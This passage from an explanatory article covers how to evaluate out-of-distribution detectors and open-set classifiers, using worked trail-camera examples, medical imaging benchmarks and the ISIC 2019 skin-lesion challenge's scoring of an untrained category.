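The subsets are misleading for only some kinds of model. Vision-language models with no specific training on these tasks showed positive correlations on the chosen images, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

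The publicity went further than the correlations support. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a co-author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, says that the best average model could be the worst for "6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation across thousands of models shows a tendency, but does not establish that the best model does worst on that data. The published abstract is more cautious than an earlier version. Salaudeen and colleagues now write that the usual positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging over different kinds of image, where they had previously written "often".

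Most evaluators cannot train thousands of models, but they can check for this problem in the few they are choosing between. They can group the shifted images by any recorded attribute, such as diagnosis, scanner or time of day, and compare the models' recalls within each group. After comparing the two invented fox classifiers this way, a ranger who works mainly from night pictures would choose the one with the lower overall score.

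## Testing images that belong to no known class

The camera's classifier has to label a badger "empty", "deer" or "fox". Its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. A probability of 80% for "fox" only means the picture looks more like a fox than like a deer or an empty frame.

Developers can let a classifier decline to label a picture by adding a detector. The detector gives each picture an unfamiliarity score and flags the picture if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score is 1 minus the highest class probability, which is 0.20 for this badger. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) says such a detector must keep accuracy high on known classes and reject unknown ones,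 without retraining the classifier or calibrating on unknown images.

Detecting images that belong to no known class is different from catching the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the second task misclassification detection. If fox is a known class, a fox labelled "deer" is a mistake but not an unknown-class image.

### Three measures on 25 pictures

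Suppose a detector scores 20 pictures of known classes and five of badgers. The table lists them from most to least unfamiliar. Precision at each row is the share of pictures from the top through that row that show badgers.

| Score | Picture | Badgers so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Badger | 1 | 1/1 = 100% |
| 0.85 | Fox | 1 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 0.75 | Badger | 2 | 2/3 = 67% |
| 0.70 | Badger | 3 | 3/4 = 75% |
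| 0.62 | Deer | 3 | 3/5 = 60% |
| 0.50 | Badger | 4 | 4/6 = 67% |
| 0.45 | Fox | 4 | 4/7 = 57% |
| 0.35 | Badger | 5 | 5/8 = 63% |
| 0.10 | 17 known pictures | 5 | 5/25 = 20% |

AUROC is the chance that a random unknown-class image gets a higher score than a random known-class image. There are 5 × 20 = 100 pairs of a badger and a known picture. The badger at 0.90 outscores all 20 known pictures, the next two outscore 19 each, and the last two outscore 18 and 17. That makes 93 pairs out of 100, so AUROC is 0.93. Random scores would give about 0.5. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of unknown images flagged against the share of known images flagged as the threshold moves.)

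FPR95 is the share of unknown images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to keep 95% of known images. Here, keeping 19 of the 20 known images means flagging every score above 0.62. The detector then accepts two of the five badgers, those scoring 0.50 and 0.35, so FPR95 is 40%.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, summarises what share of the flags are right as the detector finds more badgers. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each row where a new badger appears, which here gives (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.63) / 5 = 0.74. Random scores would give an AUPR of about 0.20, the share of badgers in the test.

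### Which side is "positive"?

The 40% figure is calculated with known images as the positive class, so a false positive is a badger that the detector accepts. Other papers treat unknown images as positive. The threshold must then flag at least 95% of the badgers, which means all five, and a false positive is a known image that the detector flags. It flags three of the 20 known images, so the same detector with the same scores has an "FPR95" of 15%.

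AUPR changes too. With known images as the positive class it is 0.98 instead of 0.74. AUROC is 0.93 either way.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, as well as papers with no stated convention. The choice matters because developers can set a threshold that keeps 95% of known images without having any unknown ones, while a threshold that catches 95% of unknown images depends on which unknown images the evaluator collected.

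### When unknown images are rare

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 images show unknown classes, and that the detector accepts 95% of known images and flags 70% of unknown ones. It then flags 495 of the 9,900 known images and 70 of the 100 unknown ones. Only 70 of the 565 flags, or about 12%, are correct, and the detector misses 30 unknown images.

In general, if u is the share of unknown images, t the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of known images it flags, then

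precision of the flags = u × t / (u × t + (1 − u) × f)

| Unknown images | Flags per 10,000 pictures | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,150 | 700 | 61% |
| 1% | 565 | 70 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 507 | 7 | 1.4% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in all three rows because each treats known and unknown images separately. AUPR, however, falls as unknown images become rarer. In the 25-picture example, it would fall from 0.74 to 0.34 if there were ten copies of every known picture.

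Whether 12% is too low depends on what happens to the flagged pictures. A ranger who looks through all 565 finds 70 of the 100 strange animals, while 565 pictures chosen at random would contain about six. But a system that deletes flagged pictures would delete 495 good ones along with those 70. For half the flags to be right, the detector could flag at most 0.7% of known images. When unknown images are this rare, a threshold that keeps 99% of known images may therefore be a more useful test than one that keeps 95%.

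Saadati, Balu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification*, tested detectors on networks that recognise 142 insect species with accuracies from 80% to 97.5%. The preferred combination of network and detector had an AUROC of only 0.72. At the threshold the researchers chose, it accepted 69% of known images and flagged 69% of unknown ones. If 1% of a farmer's pictures showed something unknown, only about 2% of its flags would be right, because it would also flag nearly a third of the pictures of known species. For the two larger networks, raising accuracy on known species did not improve the best detector.

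### Which known images does the detector reject?

An overall rejection rate, like accuracy, averages over classes and can hide large differences between them. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 known images, the intended 5%. Nine of these could come from a common class with 900 images and 41 from a rare class with 100, so the detector would reject 1% of the common class and 41% of the rare one. An evaluator can detect this gap by counting the flagged images in each row of the confusion matrix. The 95% interval for the rare class runs from 32% to 51%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

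The overall share of known images that the detector flags also depends on how common each class is. If the two classes became equally common, the same detector would flag 21%.

AUROC splits up in the same way. If AUROC<sub>k</sub> is the chance that a random unknown image outscores a random image of class k, then

AUROC = Σ (share of known images in class k) × AUROC<sub>k</sub>

With 0.95 for the common class and 0.60 for the rare one, the overall figure is 0.915.

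Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how unequal rejection is in practice. They set one threshold to keep 95% of known images, then grouped the images by the label the classifier gave them. They also tried a separate threshold for each label. These are four of their seven classifiers, with the highest logit as the measure of familiarity:

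| Known images | Labels | Share kept per label, one threshold | Unknown accepted, one threshold | Unknown accepted, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91% to 98% | 39% | 42% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 76% to 100% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 84% to 100% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 73% to 100% | 57% | 65% |

Some of the spread is due to chance. With about 50 pictures per label, as in ImageNet's usual test set, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured standard deviation was 4.8 points, so some of the spread reflects real differences.

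Separate thresholds narrowed the range in the share of images kept per ImageNet class to between 90% and 95%, but the detector then accepted more unknown images. This trade-off is not inevitable, since on CIFAR-100 the detector accepted slightly fewer. On CIFAR-10, the shares kept had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, much less than chance would produce on new images. This suggests that Guarrera and colleagues set and tested the thresholds on the same images, which may partly explain why the shares were so even. They acknowledge that the method works poorly for classes with very few images, where unequal rejection is most likely to matter.

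Grouping images by predicted label can also hide the problem. A fox that the classifier labels "empty" counts under "empty", so the evaluator needs to group images by true class to see how often the classifier rejects real foxes.

### Detectors trained on unequal classes

The classes in those tests were mostly similar in size. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Three different detectors tended to flag images of rare known classes as unknown, and the unknown images they accepted were mostly labelled as common classes. In the wood, such a detector would tend to reject foxes as unknown and label the badgers it accepts as "empty".

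Liu and colleagues explain this with a correction factor. A detector estimates the probability that an image is known. To get the probability that would apply if all classes were equally common, they multiply that estimate by

β = Σ γ<sub>k</sub> × (classifier's probability for class k) / (prevalence of class k in training)

If γ<sub>k</sub> is 1 divided by the number of classes, β for the camera is 6.7 when the classifier gives fox a probability of 1 (0.33 / 0.05) and 0.42 when it gives empty frame a probability of 1 (0.33 / 0.80). The correction therefore makes the detector more likely to accept apparent foxes and less likely to accept apparent empty frames. A factor of 6.7 can push a probability above 1, so Liu and colleagues let the network learn γ during training and penalise impossible values. They report better detection on three unbalanced datasets. But β depends only on the classifier's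 probabilities, so a badger gets the same boost as a fox if the classifier gives both the same probabilities.

*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (2024) runs the detection test twice, once with only common classes as the known images and once with only rare ones. Any evaluator could copy this simple check.

Accuracy figures that cover only the images a detector accepted can also be misleading. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that a detector which flags many images from known classes tends to remove the hard ones, so the classifier looks accurate on the rest. Rare classes can suffer from both misclassification and wrongly flagged images. In the same paper, a standard method was 54% accurate on the common classes of an unbalanced version of ImageNet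 and 21% accurate on the rare ones, before accounting for flagged images.

Saadati and colleagues found that unequal numbers of insects hardly affected two of their three detectors. But their experiment varied only the pictures used to train the detectors, and those two detectors calculate their scores directly from the finished classifier. They also report overall AUROC, which could stay the same while rejection shifted from one species to another.

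### The critique of AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every known image 0.49 and every unknown image 0.51 has a perfect AUROC of 1, and so does one that gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a user would much prefer the second, because almost any threshold would work for it, while the first would fail if the threshold were slightly off.

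They propose the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC, for scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator plots the share of known images flagged against the threshold, does the same for the share of unknown images missed, and averages the areas under the two curves. Lower is better. The areas have a simple meaning: the first equals the average score of the known images, and the second equals 1 minus the average score of the unknown ones. So

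AUTC = (average known score + 1 − average unknown score) / 2

AUTC is 0.49 for the first detector above and 0.05 for the second. For the 25 pictures, it is (0.181 + 1 − 0.640) / 2, or 0.27.

AUTC can also favor a detector that makes more errors. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0 to 80% of known images and 1 to the rest, and a score of 1 to 80% of unknown images and 0 to the rest. Its AUTC is 0.20, far better than the 0.49 of the detector that separates the two groups perfectly, yet it misclassifies 20% of each group at any threshold between 0 and 1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues themselves note that AUTC changes when the scores are rescaled and that it weights both kinds of error equally. They recommend reporting it alongside error rates at a fixed threshold.

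Their argument about thresholds is stronger than the case for the new measure. Benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each collection of unknown images, which nobody can do in use. They tested two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP, with a single threshold that flagged 5% of known images:

| Unknown images | AUROC, ODIN | Missed, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | Missed, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
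| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 99.1% | 4% | 97.4% | 14% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11% | 99.1% | 5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 51% | 99.1% | 5% |

ODIN missed half the house numbers despite an AUROC of 89.9%. With a threshold chosen for the house numbers, it would have missed 19% of them and flagged 19% of the known images.

### A medical benchmark

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images. They used 14 datasets to build three benchmarks, each with its own classifier. One classifier sorts small crops of tumour tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. Another names the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. Each benchmark includes shifted images, "near" unfamiliar images such as tissue from other tumours, and "far" ones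 such as heart scans for the brain classifier. The researchers tuned the detectors on one part of the unfamiliar data and tested them on another.

These are the AUROCs of four detectors on the near images, which Gutbrod and colleagues consider the most important for patient safety:

| Detector | What it uses | Tissue | Instruments | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Features from all layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
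| ViM | Late features and logits | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| MDS | Late features | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| MSP | Highest probability | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) was barely better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images, partly because the instrument classifier was more confident on unfamiliar tools. When it predicted "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar videos but 94% on videos of robotic instruments from another kind of operation. Detectors that used features did better on medical images, while those that used probabilities or logits did better on ImageNet, so a ranking based on everyday photos is a poor guide to which detector will work best in a hospital.

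Gutbrod and colleagues warn that MDSEns's results, which make the problem look nearly solved, are potentially misleading. Its AUROC was about 99% on five tissue sets with other tumours, scanners or stains. On the two sets from the same laboratory and scanner as the training data, where only the tumour differed, it was 72% and 74%, so MDSEns mostly detects a change of equipment. It also separated the original tissue from the same kind of tumour on other scanners with an AUROC of 99%, so a hospital with a new scanner might find nearly everything flagged.

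Some of the near images belong to known classes. A dividing cell from another tumour still belongs to the dividing-cell class, and some of the near brain images are CT scans of the same patients. Gutbrod and colleagues included images on which they expected the classifier to be unreliable, even if its list contained the right label.

They scored the classifiers by F1 instead of accuracy because the known classes were unequal in size. The brain data contain 944 scans of healthy people and 288 of people with Alzheimer's, so a classifier that always answered "healthy" would be 77% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 43%. The three classifiers had F1 scores of 82%, 80% and 74%. This change affects only the scoring of known classes.

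In the benchmark, unfamiliar images outnumber known ones on average by 24 to 1 for tissue and 59 to 1 for instruments, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues expect clinics to see mostly known images. At 24 to 1, random scores would give an AUPR of 96% with unfamiliar images as the positive class and 4% with known ones, so they report the harmonic mean of the two AUPRs. They define FPR95 by the threshold that keeps 95% of known images, but their tissue figures appear to be shares of known images flagged as unfamiliar, because all are multiples of 1/251 and the test had 251 known images.

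### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores and benchmarks will not fix these detectors. Some detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, and others measure whether a picture's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the picture comes from outside the training distribution.

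Images from known classes can make a classifier unsure, as ImageNet photos with several valid labels do. Detectors based on logits or probabilities distinguished these photos from unknown-class images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images from unknown classes can also have features similar to those of known classes. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had not needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so dogs' features overlapped with cats', and a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.54 on dogs.

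To find out how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, although a real detector has no unknown images to train on. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set was more than five points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but their classifier could only draw a straight boundary, and a more flexible one might do better. In a separate test with four networks, keeping only the features most useful for a given set of unknown images raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best features for one set made detection worse on others.

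They also consider the obvious remedies:

- Adding an "anything else" class works if its training examples resemble what turns up later. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of outside images improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%.
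- Measuring how much the network's answers depend on its limited training data works less well as the data grow, because that uncertainty shrinks even though unknown classes still exist.

A model that estimates how probable each picture is among the known images has the same flaw. In a one-dimensional example, values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for known images and around 2 for unknown ones. A value of −2 is rarer among known images than 1.5 is, so the model flags −2 first. But an unknown image is about 2.7 times as likely as a known one to have the value 1.5, and about 400 times less likely to have the value −2. Flagging by rarity has an AUROC of 0.86 here, against 0.92 for a detector that also uses the distribution of unknown images.

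One response is that some failures are caused by errors in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that included a class from the training data among its "unknown" images. Correcting this error raised AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91. The paper calls its finding complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, because correcting a benchmark doesn't give a detector the information it lacks.

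Another response is practical: a detector can be useful without answering the question perfectly, if it sends enough of the right pictures to a person. That is a claim about errors, so the evaluator has to test it as one. A fox in infrared may be unfamiliar but correctly labelled, and a deer in broad daylight may be familiar but mislabelled. Counting flags separately for correct answers, mistakes on known classes and unknown-class images shows which of these the detector catches. (A single score can also combine detection with classification, at the price of hiding that difference.)

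### Giving the model names for the unknown

With a vision-language model such as CLIP, which matches pictures to texts, developers can add texts for things that are not on the list. If the camera's classifier also had the texts "badger" and "hare", it could flag any picture that matched those better than "deer" or "fox". The usual score is

familiarity = similarity to known names / (similarity to known names + similarity to added names)

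where each similarity is a sum over the names, after a step that greatly magnifies the best matches.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested this on 655 unusually difficult images. They took them from ImageNet's own test set, where each image had an official label that turned out to be wrong. Annotators checked 2,597 suspect images and kept those that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb with the label "electric ray". Because ImageNet's makers collected these images along with the known ones, a detector gets little help from differences in style. The table gives FPR95, the share of unknown images accepted, for eight vision-language models:

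| Names added to the 1,000 classes | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 72% | 87% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 75% | 69% | 80% |
| About 20 lookalikes per class, written by a language model | 59% | 51% | 73% |
| The true names of the unknown classes | 14% | 6% | 34% |

The last row shows that most of these models can distinguish unknown images from known ones when given the right words, but it is not a usable detector because it needs the answers in advance. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the missing vocabulary is the main obstacle. This partly answers Li and colleagues, since the features were good enough, but it also supports their point that a detector needs some information about what the unknown images will be.

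Eight ordinary classifiers, with the best of 21 detectors for each, accepted between 64% and 80% of the same images. Results for one of them show why AUROC and FPR95 should be reported together. Its best AUROC was 84% on these images and 83% on an older, larger set, but its best FPR95 was 65% on these images and 48% on the older set. The sampling error on 655 images is at most about 4 points, too small to explain the difference in FPR95. We should not treat the high rates as typical, because every image had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet.

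In all these tests, the evaluator sets a threshold on a score. A chatbot that can answer "none of these" gives a decision instead of a score, so the evaluator measures how often it gives that answer for unknown images and for each known class, and gets no curve. Suppose one chatbot rejects 70% of unknown images and 5% of known ones, and another rejects 80% and 12%. If 1% of 10,000 images are unknown, the second correctly rejects ten more unknown images but wrongly rejects 693 more known ones. It is better only if accepting an unknown image is more than about 69 times as bad as rejecting a known one.

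## Scoring known and unknown classes together in a skin-lesion challenge

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a detector separates known images from unknown ones. A detector can do this perfectly even if the accompanying classifier labels every fox as a deer, and *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) criticizes AUROC for this reason. Ranking whole systems requires a score that covers both detection and classification, and there are two common ways to build one.

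### "Unknown" as one more class

The evaluator can add a row and a column called "unknown" to the confusion matrix. Recall on the new class is the share of unknown-class images that the system flags. A known image that it flags by mistake counts as an error in that image's own row. With K known classes,

balanced accuracy = (Σ recall<sub>k</sub> + recall on unknown) / (K + 1)

This score needs only the system's decisions, so it also works for a chatbot that can answer "none of these". But the weight of the unknown class depends on the number of known classes. It is a quarter for the camera in the wood, a ninth in a test with eight known classes, and about a thousandth on ImageNet.

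### Correct classifications at a fixed false-acceptance rate

The other method fixes the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of unknown-class images that the system accepts, and then counts what the system still gets right. Dhamija, Günther and Boult introduced it in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018). The correct classification rate is

CCR = known images that the system accepts and labels correctly / all known images

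Take the 25 pictures from the badger test, and suppose that the classifier mislabels two of the 20 known ones: the fox with the score of 0.85 and one of the 17 most familiar pictures. A looser threshold lets in more known pictures and more badgers:

| Badgers accepted | Known pictures accepted | Accepted and correct | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 17 | 16 | 80% |
| 1 of 5 | 18 | 17 | 85% |
| 2 of 5 | 19 | 18 | 90% |
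| 5 of 5 | 20 | 18 | 90% |

In the last row the system accepts everything, so CCR equals ordinary accuracy.

In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported CCR at several false-acceptance rates, averaging each figure over six collections of unknown-class images. The known images were mostly of CIFAR-10's ten kinds of object. UDG is their own method.

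| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | CCR at 10% | CCR at 1% | CCR at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 83.8% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| MCD | 83.9% | 73.0% | 62.0% | 28.0% | 12.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 88.9% | 50.5% | 68.2% | 33.9% | 20.3% |
| UDG | 93.8% | 36.2% | 82.1% | 60.0% | 34.5% |

The energy score and MCD have the same AUROC, and the energy score has a much better FPR95. But when only 1% of unknown images may be accepted, MCD correctly classifies three times as many known images. An ordinary network in the same study was 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, so a CCR of 9% means the detector rejects most of the images the network could have labelled correctly.

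The evaluator still has to choose a false-acceptance rate. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) argues that most applications need a very low one, but notes that some systems give so many images the maximum confidence that no threshold can reach it. *SmoothOperator* (2026) uses 5% and also reports the area under the curve of CCR against the false-acceptance rate. *GHOST* (2025) reports this area too, but warns that, like AUROC, it combines all thresholds even though a working system uses only one.

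Like accuracy, CCR mostly reflects the common classes, unless the evaluator calculates it for each class and averages the results.

### The 2019 challenge

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) used the extra-class method in a 2019 public contest to diagnose skin lesions from dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a lens that removes reflections. ISIC had adopted balanced accuracy the year before, and *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (2019) reports that the change significantly altered the ranking.

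Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) describe the challenge's design and results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. Teams received 25,331 training images in eight classes from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona. The 8,238 test images also included a ninth category, "not trained", for scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions absent from the training set. Sixty-four teams entered. The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 63.6%, and the next two in ISIC's final ranking had 60.7% and 59.3%.

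The median recalls over all entries varied enormously between classes:

| Class | Training images | Test images | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | 12,875 | 2,495 | 84% |
| Melanoma | 4,522 | 1,327 | 65% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 975 | 78% |
| Benign keratosis | 2,624 | 660 | 48% |
| Actinic keratosis | 867 | 374 | 30% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 165 | 34% |
| Vascular lesions | 253 | 104 | 44% |
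| Dermatofibroma | 239 | 91 | 42% |
| Untrained category | 0 | 2,047 | 1% |

(The training counts come from Dueñas Gaviria, Saker and Radeva (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning Ensemble for Skin Lesion Classification*, and the counts for the eight known test classes from Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*.)

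Rarity in training explains only part of the differences in recall between classes. Actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, had more than three times as many training images as dermatofibroma but a lower median recall.

Results also differed by hospital. The best algorithm scored 82.0% on the Vienna images, which belong to an older benchmark, and 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which the organisers had chosen to resemble everyday practice. Mean AUROC fell much less, from 0.981 to 0.907. The Barcelona images were probably harder, since both hospitals had supplied training images and neither was unfamiliar. Across the whole test set, algorithms also did worse on lesions that look unusual for their class. The top 25 recognised 83% of pigmented moles but only 35% of moles without pigment, and 71% of pigmented melanomas but 46% of the others.

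### A ninth of the score for a quarter of the images

The category missing from the training data contains 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, or 25%, but counts for one ninth of balanced accuracy. An algorithm that diagnosed every lesion from the known classes correctly but never flagged an image as unknown would score 89%.

The effect on a weaker algorithm is smaller still, because a recall of zero on the ninth class multiplies the eight-class score by 8/9. On the Barcelona images, the median score was 0.49 without the untrained category and 0.42 with it. A reader could not tell from the 0.42 alone that the typical entry had missed practically all of the untrained images. Ordinary accuracy, unusually, shows the failure more clearly. For a hypothetical algorithm with exactly the median recalls in the table, adding the untrained images would lower balanced accuracy from 53% to 47% and accuracy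 from 69% to 52%.

The weighting also gave teams little reason to try to detect unknown classes. Suppose that a detector flags 30% of the images from unknown classes but lowers recall by five points in each of the eight known classes. Balanced accuracy changes by (30 − 8 × 5) / 9, a loss of 1.1 points, although the algorithm now gets about 300 more images right. Some teams tried anyway, including the winners, who trained on outside pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts, but their algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the images from unknown classes.

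Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 dermatologists to classify images from the test set, in batches of 30. On these images, the dermatologists got 26% of the cases from classes absent from the training data right. The algorithms averaged 6%, and the top three got 1%. The top-ranked algorithms did worse than average on these cases, as one would expect if the score hardly rewarded flagging unfamiliar images.

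A contest in recognising individual animals offers an alternative. *DS@GT AnimalCLEF* (2025) describes its score, the geometric mean of balanced accuracy on known animals and balanced accuracy on unknown ones:

score = √(known part × unknown part)

The table applies both scores to the published recalls from the dermatologists' test.

| | Experts | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
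| Average recall, eight known classes | 60% | 51% | 72% |
| Recall, untrained category | 26% | 6% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy, nine classes | 56% | 46% | 64% |
| Geometric mean | 39% | 17% | 8% |

The top three algorithms score eight points higher than the experts on balanced accuracy, but they come last by a wide margin on the geometric mean. I wouldn't call the geometric mean the fairer summary, though, because an algorithm that went from recognising 1% of the untrained images to recognising 4% would double its score even though the change would affect very few patients.

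### What the algorithms called the untrained images

Both scores treat a scar labelled "mole" and a scar labelled "melanoma" as equal errors, but only the second is likely to send someone for a biopsy. On average, the top 25 algorithms gave a malignant label to 47.1% of the images from classes absent from training: 32.4% basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% melanoma and 6.9% squamous cell carcinoma. That is about 960 images, nearly all of harmless conditions. Scars, which are pink like many basal cell carcinomas, were labelled basal cell carcinoma 44% of the time. Normal variants, such as dark patches of skin, were labelled melanoma 31% of the time.

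Combalia and colleagues warn that clinical use would therefore lead to many unnecessary biopsies. The number depends on how often such lesions reach the algorithm and whether a doctor overrules it, and a test on stored images can't measure either.

On average, the same 25 algorithms flagged as unknown 11% of the images from classes they weren't trained on. The median for all entries was only 1%, so a few of the algorithms must have flagged many. Combalia and colleagues compare the 11% to guessing among nine labels, which is a little harsh because the algorithms flagged only about 3% of the images from known classes. By a rough calculation, half of their flags were right. They mistakenly flagged 2% of moles but 8% of squamous cell carcinomas.

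By the other method's measures, these algorithms had an average CCR of about 73% at a false-acceptance rate of 89%. Calculating their CCR at a false-acceptance rate of 5% would require their confidence scores, but it could be much lower. A detector no better than guessing has to reject 95% of known images to reject 95% of unknown ones, which would cut a CCR of 73% to about 4%.

Any table of results needs a separate row for the category missing from training, showing the share of its images that the system flags as unknown and the share it calls malignant. The table also needs to show the share of images wrongly flagged in each known class.

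### Later scores on the same data

Those algorithms are from 2019. Bagchi (2020), in *Learning a Meta Ensemble Technique for Skin Lesion Classification*, reported a balanced accuracy of 59.1% without a detector for the unknown class. With a detector, the AUROC for that class was only 0.544. In 2023, Dueñas Gaviria and colleagues reached first place on ISIC's live leaderboard, which accepts new entries on the 2019 test. They combined several networks, outside images and a detector based on the networks' internal features.

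Many papers never use the official test. They test on a split set aside from the 25,331 training images, which contain no examples of the untrained category. Alshmrani, Alotaibi and Alfakeeh (2026), in *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection*, report 94.7% accuracy on such a split. *MelanomaNet* (2025) reports 85.6% accuracy and 75% recall on melanoma. Alptekin and colleagues used both a split and the official test, as did Ma, Han and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

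| Work | Test images | Untrained category | Headline figure | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 winner | Official test | Included | Balanced accuracy, 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | Official test | Included | "Macro balanced accuracy", 75.4% | 54% to 56% (calculated) |
| Alptekin and colleagues | Official test | Removed | Balanced accuracy, 65% | 65% |
| Ma and colleagues, extended version | Split | Absent | "Macro balanced accuracy", 84.3% | 72% |
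| Alshmrani and colleagues | Split | Absent | Accuracy, 94.7% | 84.5% |
| Alptekin and colleagues | Split | Absent | Macro-F1, 0.91 | At least 83% (calculated) |

The 65% from November 2026 covers only the eight known classes, while the winning 63.6% from 2019 also includes the unknown class. On the known classes alone, the 2019 winner averaged (9 × 63.6 − 1.6) / 8, or about 71%. If the newer system had also been tested on images from the unknown class and had flagged none of them, it would have scored 58%, roughly level with fourth place in 2019.

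Splits give higher scores than the official test mainly for reasons other than the missing category. Alptekin and colleagues' macro-F1 of 0.91 on their split requires an average recall of at least 83%, because precision can't exceed 100%. Their average recall on the same eight classes was at least 18 points lower on the official test. Harder test images may explain part of the drop. Their split also divided images rather than lesions, so photographs of one lesion could end up in both training and test data, whereas ISIC kept all photographs of a lesion in the same set.

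Ma and colleagues did include the untrained images, but their 75.4% is not the challenge's score. For each class they average recall with specificity, the share of all other images that do not receive the label. Specificity is high for almost any classifier with nine labels, and a program that always answered "mole" would score 50% on this measure, against 11% on the challenge's. Their accuracy of 70.2% puts average specificity between 95% and 97%, which leaves an average recall of 54% to 56%. That would have ranked between ninth and twelfth in 2019. (The same calculation for their split gives 71% to 74%, and the recalls they publish for it average 72%.)

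Even so, their system may be much better than the 2019 entries at spotting untrained conditions. At 70.2% accuracy, it classified about 5,785 of the 8,238 images correctly. If it labelled 80% of the known images correctly, as the extended version did on the split, it must have flagged about 40% of the untrained ones, which is more than the dermatologists did on their sample. But if it did better on the known classes, it could have flagged far fewer, and the published table for the official test gives only averages.
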